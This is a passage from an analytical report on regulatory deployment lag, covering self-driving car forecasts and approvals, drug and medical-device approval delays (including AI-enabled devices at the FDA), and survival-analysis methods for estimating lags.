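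The same happened in July 2025, when Musk predicted "autonomous ride-hailing in about half the population of the US" by December, subject to regulatory approval, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026). Brooks also pointed to permits as the reason Tesla had not expanded to six more cities by the end of the year. But two of those cities, Dallas and Houston, are in Texas, where Tesla was already operating in Austin and kept monitors in its cars until January 2026. Permits are a better explanation for California, which requires several.

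In January 2026 Musk forecast that fully autonomous Teslas would cover at least a quarter of the United States, and perhaps half, by December, "pending regulatory approval". In early December only Texas and Florida had such a service. Those states have about 16% of the US population, and the cars serve only parts of their cities. Tesla also had approval in Las Vegas but had not launched there.

Musk's caveat about regulatory approval was right at least once. In August 2022 he hoped to release Full Self-Driving widely in the United States by the end of the year, and "potentially in Europe, depending on regulatory approval". The American release came that November, because a supervised system needed no approval there. The first European approval came in April 2026. The Dutch review accounts for only part of that delay, since it began about two years after the American release.

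Audi in 2018 and Zoox in late 2025 also faced real legal obstacles, and the phrase deserves more weight when a company can point to one.

### Did naming regulation make forecasts better?

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed industry leaders every two years since 2021. About 60% of them called regulation the biggest bottleneck in both 2021 and 2023, according to McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*. Yet between the two surveys, their expected dates for Level 4 and Level 5 slipped by two to three years on average, at least as much as the time that had passed.

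The rules had improved in the meantime, with new German and EU frameworks for driverless vehicles and a higher UN speed limit for Level 3. If regulation had been the main obstacle, the forecast dates should have moved earlier or at least stayed the same. McKinsey suggested that technical obstacles, scarce capital and unfinished rules had all contributed to the delay. Respondents work for companies in the industry, so they may find it easier to blame regulators than their own engineers. But the survey doesn't prove them wrong about regulation, because they may have been thinking of countries without any rules.

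A newer comparison gives more support to taking regulation seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asked a panel what share of American ride-hailing trips Level 4 cars would provide in 2027. The experts' median forecast was 7.3%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), said 2.2%. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says his forecast is lower because he gives more weight to regulatory and physical barriers, with companies going city by city through "regulation after regulation".

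He forecast the share by doubling it every year from 0.27% in late 2024, which gives 0.27 × 2³ = 2.2% in 2027 and 0.27 × 2⁶ = 17.3% in 2030. He gave regulation, manufacturing and capital as reasons not to go above that trend.

So far, the lower forecast of 2.2% for 2027 looks better than the higher one of 7.3%. Waymo grew from about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024 to more than 500,000 in October 2026. If the whole market stayed the same size, Waymo's share is now around 0.9%, and it would have to grow about 2.4 times to reach 2.2% or about eight times to reach 7.3%. Mayland's forecast probably looks better because he considered everything that slows a rollout, not because he focused on regulation. He also warned that an accident could bring a regulatory backlash, and a year of flat growth would halve his figures.

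### What surveys expected in 2025 and 2026

McKinsey questioned 91 decision-makers in January 2025, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*. Their dates had slipped again, but by one to two years. McKinsey's *Where to next?* gives the main ones:

- robotaxis at large scale worldwide in 2030, one year later than in the 2023 survey;
- private cars that drive themselves in cities, at least in pilot projects, in 2032 instead of 2030;
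- fully autonomous lorries viable by 2032 instead of 2031.

McKinsey's 2023 article had already said "by 2030" for robotaxis, so some of that one-year slip may be rounding.

High cost was now the biggest complaint, and regulation and liability ranked in the middle. The 2023 survey asked about bottlenecks to adoption and the later one about difficulties in development, where one would expect cost to matter more, so the difference may not reflect a change of mind. The answers on Level 3 are better evidence that opinion shifted. In 2023, 52% of respondents expected the mass market for private cars to move to Level 3 or higher. In 2025 only 39% did, and 49% expected advanced Level 2 to dominate by 2035. Goldman Sachs' *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* had already cut its forecast for Level 3 in 2030 from about 12% of new cars to at most 10%. Even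 the lower forecast seems high after the withdrawals by Mercedes and BMW.

The World Economic Forum (2023) blamed cost, regulation and market availability for the slow spread of self-driving private cars. The World Economic Forum (2025) later wrote that robotaxis had proved feasible but that the cost of software, infrastructure and expansion was slowing them down. It expected large fleets in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States, and thought Europe would remain cautious until at least 2030. Experts interviewed for *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) gave dates between 2030 and 2040 for the arrival of Level 4 there.

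Consultants had become more optimistic by January 2026, when *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026) described momentum returning after a period of disillusion and company exits. Events in the United States since then support this view. Waymo tripled its number of cities in ten months, and Tesla removed its monitors in Texas. The forecasts for American robotaxis from early 2025 may therefore turn out slightly too late, unlike earlier forecasts. The European ones depend more on law, because the EU limits robotaxi registrations and UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force.

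## Medicines and medical devices: how approval delays have been measured

Researchers have measured approval delays for much longer in medicine than in the car industry. In 1973 the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell showed that new drugs generally reached British patients before American ones, and others have compared launch dates between countries ever since. Later work found that regulators cause only part of the delay, because drug companies also launch late, or never, where prices are low.

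A drug maker tests a compound in animals, then usually in three rounds of human trials, and then sends the results to the regulator. The regulator's review is the easiest part to measure because its start and end are recorded. But the regulator also affects the length of the trials, because it decides what evidence it will accept. Studies of review times therefore miss some of the regulator's effect, while studies of launch dates include all of it but mix it with delays the company chose.

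### The drug lag between Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States both tightened their rules after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved it, but in 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Britain set up a safety committee in 1963, and companies cooperated with it voluntarily until 1971. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, describes the British system as cooperative, flexible about proof of effectiveness, and more reliant on monitoring after launch.

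*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared drug launches in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. The full counts appear in Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The counts are in "drug-years". One drug-year is a year in which one drug is on sale in one country but not the other.

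| Drugs on sale by the end of 1971 | Number | Average lead in years | Drug-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries, launched in the same year | 14 | None | 0 |
| Both countries, Britain first | 43 | 2.8 | 120 |
| Both countries, US first | 25 | 2.4 | 59 |
| Britain only | 77 | 3.3 so far | 256 |
| US only | 21 | 3.2 so far | 68 |

The measured lag depends on which drugs are counted. Across the 82 drugs available in both countries, Britain's average net lead was (120 − 59) ÷ 82 = 0.74 years, or about nine months. Including the 98 drugs available in only one country, with their wait counted up to the end of 1971, raises it to (376 − 127) ÷ 180 = 1.4 years. Counting only the drugs available in both countries therefore cuts the measured lag almost in half.

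These figures cannot show how much of the lag the FDA caused, because a launch date doesn't indicate whether the agency was still reviewing an application or the company had never submitted one. Some of the 77 British drugs may have had too small an American market to justify the trials.

Wardell and Lasagna looked for better evidence in the years 1972 to 1974, when the FDA was modernising its reviews and Britain's new compulsory system was becoming more bureaucratic. If strict regulation caused the lag, the gap between the two countries should have narrowed, and it did in most areas. Britain lost its lead in antibacterial drugs, though not in drugs for the stomach and bowel. This suggests that regulation contributed to the lag, but the period covered only two and a half years, and companies might have filed more American applications for other reasons.

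The lag did not narrow much. *The drug lag*, a later count covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain had launched 114 drugs first and the United States 41. Britain's average lead was 60.7 months, while the United States led by an average of 28.9 months on the drugs it launched first. The lag was as long in 1983 to 1987 as it had been in 1978 to 1982.

### Cost or protection

Wardell and Lasagna concluded that American patients had lost more than they gained. One of their best examples is propranolol, a beta-blocker for the heart, which reached the United States three years after Britain, and then only for minor uses. The FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973 and still had not approved it for high blood pressure by 1975. American doctors could legally prescribe it for those conditions, but doing so weakened their position if a patient sued.

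Their boldest estimate concerns sleeping pills. Britain approved a benzodiazepine for sleep about five years before the United States did, and overdoses of these drugs are much less dangerous than overdoses of barbiturates. American records for 1966 and 1969 list 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills, a rate that implies at least 3,700 over five years. In New Zealand the safer pill had taken a third of the market, so they judged that a third of the American deaths, about 1,200, were preventable.

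The New Zealand figure also reflects official encouragement, since the national poisons centre had written to every doctor recommending such pills. Approval alone would probably have saved fewer lives in the United States. But the American records missed many deaths, so the true number was higher.

The case for protection depends on how much harm the FDA kept out of the United States, and Wardell and Lasagna found little. Britain withdrew a few toxic drugs, such as the arthritis drug ibufenac, after early warnings from its monitoring system. Among more than 6,000 hospital patients in a North American study, 27 died from their treatment, and only two of those deaths involved new or recent drugs. This last figure is weaker evidence of little harm than it looks, because patients in a country with few new drugs will seldom die from them.

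This evidence is fairly convincing for ordinary side effects but much less so for disasters. A decade without a second thalidomide in Britain is weak evidence about the chance of one, just as 24 million km without a serious incident is weak evidence about whether Tesla's system causes fewer deaths.

The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, accepted that there was a lag but denied that patients had suffered, according to Time's *Medicine*. He said that no other country had a major advance that Americans lacked, and that the agency could move fast for something like a proven cancer drug. Benzodiazepines and beta-blockers make the claim about other countries hard to defend. The claim about speed is more plausible. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quotes an FDA lawyer who said that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. The FDA did approve it decades later,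 in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

Schmidt also described why officials might be too cautious. In remarks quoted by Econlib, an online economics library, he said that congressional hearings criticising the approval of new drugs were too frequent to count, and that staff who approved a controversial drug could expect an investigation, while delays were not investigated. American doctors were also poorly placed to complain about delays. When Wardell asked physicians in Rochester, New York, about twelve drugs on sale in Britain, the average respondent had heard of 1.6 of them.

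### User fees and faster reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The agency used the fees to hire reviewers and committed to deciding on most standard applications within 12 months and most urgent ones within six. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the General Accounting Office.

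The fees were probably a major cause of the faster reviews, since a backlog shrinks when more people work on it. A before-and-after comparison can't show exactly how much they contributed, because in 1992 the FDA also began approving some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit. Faster reviews also don't prove that the earlier waiting was wasted.

By the 2000s the FDA was reviewing drugs faster than the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that the median total review time for drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 was 322 days at the FDA and 366 at the EMA. For 2011 to 2015 the medians were 306 and 383 days.

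Patients' waits differed by more than the two or three months between American and European review times. *Availability and Affordability of Drugs With a Conditional Approval* examined 13 medicines that the EMA had approved early, on incomplete evidence. The United States had approved nine of them, a median of 355 days before Europe. Faster reviews can't account for nearly a year, so companies probably applied in the United States first. The result is only suggestive, because the sample was small and included only drugs that Europe had given special treatment.

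*Availability of New Medicines in the US and Germany* (Blankart, Naci and Chandra, 2022) compared more medicines and found a smaller gap. It covered 599 approvals from 2004 to 2018. The United States had 92% of the medicines that either country had approved, and Germany had 80%, with a median delay of four months behind the United States. In the earlier period, the United States had lagged behind Britain.

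Whether faster approval made drugs less safe is still disputed. The auditors found that about 3.1% of the drugs the FDA approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with about 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Each group had only a couple of hundred drugs, so the difference is about one drug.

Deadlines may have been a bigger problem than review speed. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Downing's group later studied drugs from 2001 to 2010 and also found more safety problems after approvals close to a deadline. Reviewers could have rushed, or the hardest cases could have taken until the deadline, and neither study can fully separate these explanations.

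In 2012 the FDA created the Breakthrough Therapy programme, which gives makers of promising drugs early and frequent advice. Chandra, Kao and colleagues found that it cut clinical development time by 23% without worsening the drugs' later safety record. Firms with less experience benefited most. This is good evidence that uncertainty about what the regulator wanted accounted for some of the trial time. But the FDA picks these drugs because they look promising, so the programme might not save as much time for ordinary ones.

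### Prices and the choice of where to launch

After a regulator approves a drug, the company still decides whether to launch it. Danzon, Wang and Wang (2005), in *The impact of price regulation on the launch delay of new drugs*, tracked 85 new drugs, launched between 1994 and 1998, in 25 markets, 14 of them in the EU. Of the 2,125 possible launches, 55% took place. Companies launched 73 of the drugs in the United States, 66 in Germany, 64 in Britain, 26 in Portugal and 13 in Japan.

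An average delay can't describe launches that never happened, so Danzon and colleagues used a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that a drug will launch in a country in the next month, given that it hasn't launched there yet. The Cox model, a common version, has this form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard t months after the drug's first launch anywhere, x is a characteristic of the market such as its expected price, and β measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the hazard. A drug that has not reached the market when the study ends still contributes the months it has waited.

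Suppose the baseline hazard of launch is a constant 4% a month and a low price halves it to 2%. After two years, 1 − 0.96²⁴ = 62% of drugs would have launched in the ordinary market and 38% in the low-price one. The median wait would double from 17 months to 34, even though the regulators in both countries acted the same way.

Danzon and colleagues found that countries with lower expected prices or smaller markets had fewer launches and longer delays, after allowing for income and other differences. Low prices in one country can damage sales in another, because wholesalers buy medicines where they are cheap and resell them where they are expensive, and some governments base their own prices on what their neighbours pay.

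A company might delay launching a drug in a low-price country to protect its price in a larger market. For example, a company might sell a million packs a year in Germany at €50 and be offered €30 a pack for 100,000 packs a year in Portugal, worth €3 million. If the Portuguese launch lowers the German price by more than €3, or 6%, the company loses money by launching, even if the packs cost nothing to make. Danzon and colleagues found extra delay in the countries from which drugs were likely to be resold abroad.

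The European results are the most useful for separating the effect of price from that of safety review. From 1995 companies could get a single approval for the whole EU, and biotechnology drugs had to use this route. When countries share an approval date, the length of the review can't explain why their launch dates differ. But not every drug in the study used that route, and outside the EU the model doesn't separate slow regulators from companies that applied late. It also estimates each drug's price from older drugs of a similar type, which is a rough guide for a truly new drug.

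Studies of other countries have the same problem. *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States* separates the absolute lag, whether a drug arrives at all, from the relative lag, how long patients wait. It cites a median wait of 3.7 years in China, which has been reforming its reviews since 2015. Cho and Han (2022), in *Drug Lag and Associated Factors for Approved Drugs in Korea*, used a Cox model on 424 imported drugs and found that those for rare diseases had a 27% lower hazard of approval than others. They measured the lag from a drug's first approval anywhere in the world, so it includes any time before the company applied in Korea.

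*Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products* (2026) looked at injector pens, cartridges and similar devices sold with a biological drug already in them. About 16% of those approved in the United States were not approved in Japan, mostly because Japan had not approved the drug inside. Device rules had little to do with the gap, so it would be a mistake to use the number of missing products to measure their effect.

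### The first device of a new kind

The FDA has regulated medical devices since 1976. It requires high-risk devices such as pacemakers to go through premarket approval, its strictest procedure, with evidence of safety and effectiveness that usually comes from clinical trials. Unlike drug trials, which follow an established pattern, a trial for an implant may have no precedent, and the company often has to guess which results will satisfy the agency.

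Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in review than the first device to follow it. An earlier version, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), describes the design, which covered 847 devices submitted from 1977 to 2007 in 249 FDA product codes. Each code groups devices with the same technology and purpose. Stern compared how long devices took from submission to approval according to their place in the queue within their code, controlling for the company, product type, year, priority status and the company's experience with the FDA.

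Drugs show the opposite pattern. Earlier research had found that the first drug for a disease is approved about a week faster than the second, and in Stern's analysis of 693 drugs, early drugs were also approved faster.

Stern's evidence suggests that new technology does not explain the longer wait. The FDA sometimes gives a familiar technology a new product code after a design change. In 1984 it approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electric pulses. From 1997 it put some later models in new codes. The first model in each new code still took longer to be approved, although reviewers already knew how defibrillators worked.

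Unclear requirements explain more of the delay. The FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent, a tube that holds an artery open, in 2002, but it didn't publish its criteria for these stents until 2008, after it had approved four. Across nine types of device, approvals took 6.1 months, or about 40%, less time after the agency published such guidance. Some of that reduction may have come from experience, because the agency tends to write guidance after it has seen several applications.

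Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs a pioneer at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a device to market. Competitors then benefit from the questions the pioneer has settled. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device to shrink enlarged hearts, but the FDA asked for a larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

Small companies are the least able to afford the extra delay of going first. Among makers of heart devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. A firm planning to go first therefore needs enough money for an extra half-year or more, and good reason to expect that being early will cover the cost. Tesla had both when it took its hands-off system to the Dutch regulator. It can make sense for a small firm to wait until a larger one has been through the process.

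Stern's study measures the regulator's part of the delay more directly than any comparison of launch dates, because it counts from the date the company applies. But the review period includes time the company spends answering questions, typically in at least two rounds. The data cover only approved devices, so they leave out companies that gave up or never tried. Stern does not judge whether the extra months made the devices safer.

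*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) comes closer to isolating the regulator's effect. It compares established types of device for which the FDA relaxed its requirements with types for which it did not, before and after each change. Relaxation brought more and better new devices, more competitors and lower prices, with the largest gains among small and inexperienced firms. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase. These results come from devices the FDA already understood well enough to deregulate, so they are a poor guide to the first device of a new type.

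European evidence was much thinner until recently. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the claim that the EU's newer device rules slow innovation rested largely on manufacturers' own reports, a weakness shared by McKinsey's surveys of the car industry. A newer economic model is based on patents, which run from the filing date and so lose value while a device waits for assessment. In this model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions.

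### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tabulated it. The earliest entry dates from 1995, and the first ten years produced only ten devices. The agency authorised 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, which also reports that 77% of the devices then listed were for radiology.

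| Route | What the maker must show | FDA's target for its own review | AI devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | 90 days | 1,553 |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk is safe and effective | 150 days | 40 |
| Premarket approval and any other route | Direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from trials | 180 days for premarket approval | 21 |

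The target clock stops while the FDA waits for the company to answer questions. Including these pauses, a typical 510(k) clearance for an AI device takes roughly four to five months, compared with an average of 18 months for the high-risk devices in Stern's study.

This route is fast because the maker compares its device with an earlier one. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, explains that the maker does not have to prove safety and effectiveness directly, and that each cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next. For example, an AI tool that marks possible lung nodules can be compared with a tool that already does so. The 96% share for this route therefore means that most AI devices resemble earlier ones. It doesn't show that the FDA would be equally quick with an unprecedented device.

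IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes, was the first system to diagnose a disease without a doctor interpreting the result. The FDA reviewed it quickly, authorising it in April 2018, about three months after the De Novo application. The maker had first run a trial with 900 patients, on a design it had discussed with the agency, so counting only the review would leave out most of the work that approval required.

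Many cleared tools had less evidence behind them. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported on a study of 903 AI devices listed up to August 2024. In almost a quarter of the submissions, the maker stated that it had done no clinical performance study. A review is easier to keep short when there is less evidence to check, and most of these tools leave the final decision to a doctor, much as a Level 2 car leaves responsibility with the driver.

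The list is a poor basis for estimating deployment lag. It shows how many products the FDA authorized and by which route, but not when each algorithm first worked, so it can't be used to measure the delay before each application. It also leaves out devices that companies abandoned or the FDA turned down, and the FDA warns that it is not exhaustive.

Software also keeps changing after approval, and a maker must normally make a new submission if an update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the harm it could cause. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, updates that follow it need no further submission.

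A maker of software that flags bleeding on brain scans might, for example, plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed test set and to raise no more false alarms than the old one. The maker could release a version at once if it met both requirements. The Dutch regulator, by contrast, must assess every update to Tesla's system for its effect on the exemptions.

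IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2% of the AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. Most makers therefore decide update by update whether to go back to the FDA, which may discourage them from improving a product that already sells. A plan must also stay within the device's intended use. The maker of the brain-scan software could update it to read images from a new scanner, but would need a new authorisation before selling it to detect tumours.

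## How to estimate deployment lag from past approvals

Based on the driving cases, estimates of the typical lag into Europe range from about one year to five and a half years. Most of that spread comes from differences in when forecasters start counting the wait. The rest comes from the small sample of five separate functions, one of which, the driverless taxi, still had no approved vehicle in Germany in April 2026.

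### The dates

A plus sign in the table marks a case that was still waiting, so the figure is a minimum. The capability date is the date of the first offer anywhere.

| Function and market | First offer anywhere | Rule in force | Approval | First sale in this market | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on motorway steering, Netherlands (Tesla) | October 2015, US | No specific rule | October 2015 | October 2015 | Under 1 |
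| Hands-off motorway driving, Britain (Ford) | September 2017, US | No specific rule | April 2023 | April 2023 | 67 |
| Hands-off motorway driving, Germany (BMW) | September 2017, US | Exemption | 2023 | 2023 | 64 to 75 |
| Level 3 in traffic jams, Japan (Honda) | March 2021, Japan | April 2020 | November 2020 | March 2021 | 0 |
| Level 3 in traffic jams, Germany (Mercedes) | March 2021, Japan | January 2021 | December 2021 | May 2022 | 14 |
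| Level 3 in traffic jams, Germany (Audi) | Planned for 2018 | January 2021 | None | Abandoned in May 2020 | None |
| Supervised driving on most roads, Netherlands (Tesla) | October 2020, US | Exemption | April 2026 | April 2026 | 66 |
| Supervised driving on most roads, Finland (Tesla) | October 2020, US | Exemption | None | Waiting | 73+ |
| Driverless taxi, San Francisco (Waymo) | October 2020, Arizona | State permits, in stages | August 2023 | August 2023 | 34 |
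| Driverless taxi, Germany | October 2020, Arizona | June 2022 | None by April 2026 | Waiting | 66+ |
| Paid rides without manual controls, Las Vegas (Zoox) | September 2025, free rides | Exemption | July 2026 | August 2026 | 11 |

The hands-off rows start with Super Cruise, which GM's *Cadillac Embarks On Its First-Ever Hands-Free Drive With Super Cruise™* (2017) called the first true hands-free system for the motorway. BMW Group gives only the year 2023 for its own German launch, so the launch could have been at any point in that year.

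### The launch-date model

A launch needs a working product and a rule that allows it, so nothing can start before the later of the two dates. The other periods come on top:

launch date = later of (capability date, rule date) + review + recognition abroad + commercial delay

Subtracting the capability date gives the lag:

lag = max(0, rule date − capability date) + review + recognition abroad + commercial delay

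If the rule takes effect before the product is ready, the first term, the wait for a rule, is zero. If Audi's Level 3 system was ready for Germany in July 2018, that wait was about 31 months, because the UN rule took effect in January 2021. Mercedes's approval and launch then took another 16 months. Had a rule been in force in July 2018, with the same 16 months for approval and launch, German buyers could have had a Level 3 car in November 2019 instead of May 2022. A rule in force in 2017 would not have brought the car any sooner, because there was no product to approve.

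Texas wrote its rule 63 months before its first public driverless rides, so engineering alone determined when they began. Writing a rule early doesn't change the other three terms. Drafters of an early rule also have to guess what the product will do, and may guess too narrowly. Regulation 157, for example, at first allowed automated driving only up to 60 km/h, and the 130 km/h limit took effect two years later.

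If an authority will accept an exemption application before there is a rule, the formula should use the first day it will do so as the rule date. For Tesla's supervised system, this makes the first term zero, so the 48 months before the review count as Tesla's own delay, although the lack of a rule for any similar system probably discouraged Tesla from applying earlier.

Putting average dates into the formula can also make the launch forecast too early. Suppose a product will be ready in either 2028 or 2032, with equal chances, and the rule will take effect in one of the same two years, also with equal chances and independently of the product. Each date averages 2030, but the launch has to wait for the later one, which is 2032 in three of the four combinations. The average launch date is therefore 2031, a year later than the formula gives from the two averages. If the government guarantees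 the rule for 2028, the average launch date falls to 2030, the same as the product's average.

Because the periods often overlap in practice, typical lengths taken from separate cases and added up will tend to overstate the lag.

### Cases still waiting

Suppose six functions have lags of 10, 20, 30 (still waiting), 40, 60 and 70 (still waiting) months. Using only the four that launched gives a median of 30 months. This is too short, because functions with long waits are more likely to be unfinished when someone collects the data. Treating the two unfinished waits as if they had ended gives a median of 35 months, which is also too short.

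Medical statisticians deal with this by estimating a survival curve, which here means the share of functions still waiting after each month. The usual method is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, and *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis*, a paper on prostate cancer treatment, gives its formula:

S(t) = product of (1 − d ÷ n) over every launch month up to t

Here d is the number of launches in a month, and n is the number of functions still under observation and waiting to launch just before that month. If a function's record ends while it is still waiting, it counts in n until the month its record ends and never counts in d.

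| Month | Waiting just before | Launches | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |

The curve falls below half at month 40, so the median lag is 40 months, ten more than the shortcut gives. The function still waiting at month 30 is not counted in the last two rows, but counting it earlier made each of the first two launches a smaller share of the total.

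With only six cases, the 40-month median is very uncertain. A common approximate 95% interval for it starts at 20 months and has no upper limit, because too few functions remain at the end to estimate how long the slow ones take.

The average approval lag can depend heavily on the day data collection stops. *Slovenia Becomes the 6th European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD* (Herger, 2026) counts six EU countries that had allowed Tesla's system by 10 September 2026. An average of those six lags would have left out the other 21 countries, which had the longest waits. By late November twelve countries had allowed the system, and the average would have risen even though no regulator had become slower.

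The method assumes that cases that leave the record have the same chance of the event as those that remain under observation. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* states this assumption for patients. It is reasonable when a case leaves only because the data end in December 2026, but poor when the maker has given up.

### Abandoned products

An abandoned product will never launch, so it cannot count as one that is still waiting to launch. Statisticians call this kind of outcome a competing risk. In cancer research, for example, a patient who dies of a relapse can no longer die from the treatment.

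Suppose the function at 30 months in the invented set was abandoned. A forecaster who still treats it as waiting gets a curve with 22% of functions unlaunched after 60 months, and concludes that 78% launch within five years. But only four of the six launched, which is 67%. The estimate is too high because it assumes the abandoned function would have gone on to launch at the same rate as the others. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* describes the same overestimate, using COVID-19 deaths as its example. The correct quantity is the cumulative incidence, which is the probability that a function launches by a given month, before its maker gives up on it.

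Which treatment is right depends on the question:

- For "what share of new functions will be on sale within five years?", abandonment has to count as a competing outcome.
- For "how long would the wait be if makers never gave up?", the forecaster can treat abandoned products as censored, but only if the reasons for giving up have nothing to do with the length of the wait.

*Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains that nobody can test that second condition from the data, because the launch that would have followed never happens. The condition is probably false in driving, since the long wait for a rule contributed to Audi's decision. Company lawyers had also warned Audi's executives about liability if drivers misused the system, according to Motor Authority, citing Automotive News Europe. Products facing a long and uncertain approval are more likely to be dropped, so treating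 dropped products as ordinary waiting cases makes the lag look too short.

Whether Audi's decision counts as an outcome depends on what each row represents. If each row is a maker's product, the decision is a competing outcome. If each row is a function in a market, the decision did not end Germany's wait for a Level 3 car, which lasted until Mercedes opened orders in May 2022. Functions are the better unit for forecasting when something will be available, and products are better for an investor in one company.

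Withdrawal after launch does not change the deployment lag. Mercedes and BMW dropped Level 3 in 2026, but the lag in Germany had already ended, so their decisions affect estimates of how long a product stays on sale. In countries that had never allowed Drive Pilot, Mercedes's withdrawal ended the wait without a launch and counts as abandonment.

### Where the wait starts

The measured lag depends heavily on the start date. The Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised system about 66 months after its limited American release in October 2020 and about 40.5 months after its wide release in November 2022.

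The October 2020 release went to a very small number of testers, according to The Driven's *Tesla begins roll out of full self driving* (2020), and Musk said that Tesla was starting "very slow and very cautiously". Engadget's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta releases to some drivers on October 20th* (2020) quoted him saying it was limited to "expert & careful drivers", who still had to keep their hands on the wheel. The Dutch version lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The 66 months therefore run from a hands-on test with a few drivers to a hands-off product available to any owner.

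The wide release, which Reuters reported in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America* (2022), is a better starting point for measuring the lag to the Dutch release, because both were offered to ordinary customers.

A forecaster who adopts that standard has to apply it to every row. Honda leased out only 100 Level 3 cars, so under the stricter standard the first general offer anywhere was Mercedes's in May 2022, and Germany's lag falls from 14 months to zero. The same change of definition cuts another lag by 25 months, though no regulator did anything differently in either case. The safest approach is to write down the definition before collecting dates and, if the two standards give different results, to report both.

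### Faults in the data and what to do about them

**The same product name can cover different software.** The American and European versions of Tesla's system differ, as RDW warns, and the European one has changed since its approval. The lag from the wide American release is 47 months instead of 40.5 if it is counted to the version with the lower speed margin, which Afonso reported on 3 November 2026. A forecaster can avoid this problem by defining the function by what the car does, on which roads and at what speed, and by recording the software version at the start and end of the lag. Where the versions differ, the table should give the dates of both. Usage figures can also help show when a product had matured. Drivers in the United States and Canada had covered more than 64 million hands-free miles (102 million km) with BlueCruise by the time of its British approval, according to Ford (2023).

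A company that expects regulators to refuse a function may never develop it, so the function has no capability date and no row in the data. This makes the measured lag too short, because the functions that regulation restricts most are missing. Some evidence of this effect remains. Mercedes-Benz offers its city driving assistance in the new S-Class in China first, then in the United States, and in further markets "once regulations permit". Rogers found that relaxing rules for medical devices led to more new devices, which suggests that strict rules had kept some products from being developed.

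A partial remedy is to start from functions instead of applications. The forecaster lists every function on sale in a permissive market, then adds a row for that function in each other market, whether or not anyone has applied there. The United States is a suitable starting market because it generally allows new car technology that no rule expressly forbids (Fortune, 2021). The list will still omit functions that no country would allow, so the result applies only to functions that somebody has launched somewhere.

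**Many cases that depend on one decision.** The six national approvals that Herger counted all rest on the Dutch tests. Statisticians adjust for such dependence with an effective number of cases:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is how strongly they move together, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for identical ones. Twelve countries with ρ = 0.8 give as much information as 12 ÷ 9.8, or about 1.2, independent cases. Nobody has measured ρ for these countries, but even at 0.5 the twelve would be equivalent to fewer than two. The simple remedy is to count each rule or first approval as one row. A forecaster who wants to keep all the countries can estimate the uncertainty by dropping or resampling whole groups of countries.

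Approval rules change, so the rule date should come from the first version that allows the function at the speed and on the roads in question. United Nations records show three sets of amendments to Regulation 157 between October 2021 and July 2022. A rule date of January 2021 would be right for a 60 km/h system but two years too early for one that drives at 130 km/h. If a later version forces a maker to restrict the function, as happened to Autopilot in 2019, the old row should end at that point and a new one should begin.

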